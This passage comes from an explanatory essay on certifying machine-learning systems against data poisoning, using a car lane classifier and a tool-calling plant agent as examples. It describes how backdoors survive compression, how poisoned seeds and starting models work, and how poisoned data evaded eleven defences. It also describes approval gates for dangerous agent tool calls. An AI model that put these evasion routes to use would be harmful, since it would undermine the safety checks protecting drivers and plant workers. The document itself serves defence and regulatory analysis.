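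The random seed and the order of the data need protection too. NIST describes an attack that manipulates the randomness in training to lower accuracy on chosen classes. For a vote over shards, the car maker can fix and record the seeds before any data arrive, since the proof holds even if the attacker knows them. If the defence adds random noise, the car maker must draw the seed after the data are final, because an attacker who knows the noise can plan around it. Trying many seeds and keeping the best result raises the risk of a false certificate. If each certification run has a 0.1% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is up to 2%. A computing log with more runs than the safety case mentions is a sign of this practice.

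Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. Proofs usually assume exact numbers, but computers round after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. If repeated runs on the same shard give different parameters for this reason, the car maker has to use the slower, deterministic settings that many training programs offer. Rounding can also make the box computed by an interval method slightly too small, so the program should always round the lower end down and the upper end up.

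Compression before release causes larger errors. Developers often store parameters as 8-bit numbers so that a model runs faster in a car. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, this can move each one by up to 0.004, so a certified interval 0.001 wide may no longer contain the parameter used in the car. Developers can detect this by comparing the released parameters with the certified intervals. The guarantee for a vote over shards can survive compression if the developer compresses each model separately and counts the votes of the compressed models. The guarantee is lost if the compression program adjusts itself using photos from all the firms, because one firm can then influence every model. NIST also cites an attack that makes a language model look harmless at full precision but become harmful once compressed, so tests before release should use the compressed version.

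Retraining makes the old certificate obsolete and can also break the conditions that a new one requires. To save time, a developer might start all three new models from last year's best model. If a hostile firm poisoned that model, it has influenced all three new ones. The fault is visible in the training log, where all three runs list the same starting parameters. The required budget also grows over time. A firm that delivers 2,000 photos every quarter will have supplied 8,000 after a year, so a budget of 2,000 photos no longer covers it, but a budget of one firm does.

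EASA asks applicants to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether design assumptions still hold in service. For a defence based on voting, a natural metric is the share of live frames that get a certificate. If it falls from 92% to 85% after retraining, the cause may be poisoned data or just the first snow of winter. For medical devices, US law allows a company to agree a change plan with the FDA in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes that follow the plan don't need a new application if the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan could require a minimum certified accuracy after every retraining.

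### Two systems compared

NIST recommends judging a defence on all its attributes together, because a defence may improve one and worsen another. The table lists these attributes for the lane classifier, with two ways of splitting the data, and for Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling agent. The figures for 250 shards come from Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, which has as many photos as the car maker's dataset.

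| | Lane classifier, 250 shards of photos | Lane classifier, 3 shards of whole firms | Tool-calling agent, 500 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget covered | 5 photos added or deleted, for half of the test images | Everything from one firm, on frames where all three models agree | About 249 fine-tuning examples on a typical prompt |
| Added training | 250 short runs, 2.4 hours in total | Three runs, each on about a third of the data | 500 short runs, under two hours including deployment |
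| Added response time | 250 models per frame, with 33 milliseconds available | Three models per frame | 150 seconds per call instead of 0.3 |
| Accuracy lost | More than 34 percentage points | Unknown until the car maker tests it | Unknown; the agent picks the right tool 67% of the time |
| Main assumptions | No shared influence between shards | No shared influence between shards, and no collusion between firms | No shared influence between shards, and a clean pretrained model |
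| Decision | Reject | Accept if the accuracy loss is small enough | Reject for live use |

The lane classifier with 250 shards is easy to reject. It tolerates only five altered photos, and one firm can supply 2,000. The classifier would also misread far more frames on ordinary days.

Three shards cover the attack that the car maker fears, so the decision depends on accuracy. Suppose road tests show that the vote makes two more dangerous mistakes per million kilometres than a single model trained on all the data, and that a successful backdoor would cause 400. If the vote prevents the backdoor completely, it reduces the expected harm only if the chance of such an attack is above

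$$\frac{2}{400} = 0.5\%$$

Nobody knows the chance of an attack precisely, but the car maker can judge whether it is plausibly above or below 0.5%. This judgement matters less when the vote causes a smaller loss of accuracy. If the vote causes no loss, it is worth having even if an attack is very unlikely.

The system also needs a safe response when the three models disagree. It could keep to the last lane they agreed on for a third of a second, then slow down and alert the driver. By corrupting one model, a hostile firm could still make cars slow down at two cones, which is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous, but much better than a swerve.

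The agent has the largest certified radius in the table, but rejecting its defence is still right for many uses. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant can call 150 tools, six of which can cause irreversible damage, for example by opening a valve. If the defence runs 500 models one after another, a task with ten calls would take 25 minutes. The defence also wouldn't protect the plant from pretraining backdoors or the agent's ordinary mistakes.

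The plant could instead fine-tune one model on all the data and put a small conventional program between it and the tools. The program blocks calls to the six dangerous tools unless an operator approves them. Engineers can verify it with ordinary software methods, and its protection holds for any amount of poison, including poison from pretraining. NIST describes similar designs for agents that read untrusted text, with limited permissions and well-defined interfaces. If the agent makes 1,000 calls a day and 2% of them are dangerous, operators review 20. A poisoned agent could still misuse the other 144 tools or mislead an operator into approving a bad call. But the program protects against the worst outcomes and adds almost no delay to other calls.

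The certified vote would make more sense for an agent that works overnight, starts from a model whose training the plant trusts, and passes its results to a person before they take effect.

### Writing the decision down

A regulator or an outside engineer should be able to check the car maker's decision without taking its word for anything. A short record in the safety case could look like this:

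| Entry | Lane classifier |
|---|---|
| Claim | On any frame where all three models agree, no change to one firm's photos or labels would alter the answer. |
| Outside the claim | Colluding firms in different shards, dishonest staff, tampering with the camera, and mistakes that the models learn from honest data |
| Evidence | Signed photos, the list of firms in each shard, training code, seeds, and fingerprints of the three released models |
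| How to check it | Repeat the three training runs and compare fingerprints; plant near-copies in one firm's data and confirm that only its shard changes |
| Without agreement | Keep the last agreed lane for a third of a second, then slow down and alert the driver |
| Valid until | The next retraining, a new firm, or any change to the code, hardware or compression |
| Responsible | A named person for each assumption, with the date of the last check |

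The claim leaves out words such as "secure" and "poison-proof", which nobody could test. The validity entry matters because a certificate can lapse without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

If the car maker rejects a certified defence, it should record that decision too, with the attack budget it needed the defence to cover, the budget the defence could certify and the accuracy the system would have lost. A later reviewer can then check whether a better method would change the decision.

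### Whether regulators should demand proofs

Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" want developers to define safe behaviour formally and prove that a system keeps to it. For poisoning, their best argument is that testing can't reliably detect it. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, a supplier can plant some backdoors that are infeasible to detect, and attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that passed earlier tests.

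*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes a similar case about attacks on a model's inputs. It argues that certification ends the cycle of new attacks and new defences, and that resistance to small input changes is a minimum requirement where security is critical. It also suggests that accuracy and certified robustness may not fundamentally conflict. Results for poisoning are less encouraging so far, because voting among models trained on many separate shards of the data loses a lot of accuracy on photos.

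Advocates can also argue that affordable proofs may never arrive unless regulators ask for them. NIST observes that formal verification is expensive, so fields such as avionics and cryptography use it mainly where regulations mandate it. AI developers have little reason to pay for proofs, or for research that would make them cheaper, as long as a list of tests satisfies regulators.

Critics reply that a certificate can satisfy a regulator without making anyone safer. In *Position*, which is also about altered inputs, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. They point out that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed". If a rule simply required a certificate, a car maker whose suppliers each deliver 2,000 photos could meet it with a certificate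 that covers only five poisoned ones. Advocates could answer that the rule should also set how many poisoned photos a certificate must cover, but regulators would then need evidence about attackers, and hardly any exists.

The critics' other main argument is that lost accuracy harms people every day, while few poisoning attacks have been documented. Access controls, filters, tests, monitoring and fallbacks can be applied to large models now, and some of them also help against attacks that no certificate covers. NIST considers testing useful even without a guarantee, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack more trouble than it is worth. If an attack succeeds, investigators can sometimes use poison forensics to trace it to the poisoned examples and find out who supplied them.

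Layered defences are vulnerable because their layers may not fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures were independent. But an attacker who knows all three can design poisoned data that passes them all, and Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data got past 11 defences. NIST suggests that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing when they rely on models in high-stakes settings.

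A general requirement for certificates would be premature because it would exclude almost every large language model from safety-critical work or fill safety cases with vacuous bounds. EASA's initial limit on assurance levels addresses the same uncertainty by restricting where developers may use machine learning, instead of requiring proofs they can't yet produce.

Regulators could reasonably require a written threat model for every safety-critical system, and a certificate wherever one costs as little as the three lane models might. For other systems, they could require an external limit that holds however the model behaves, like the program that guards the plant's valves. Advocates of guaranteed safety would still want proofs about the model itself, but developers could meet these requirements with existing methods.
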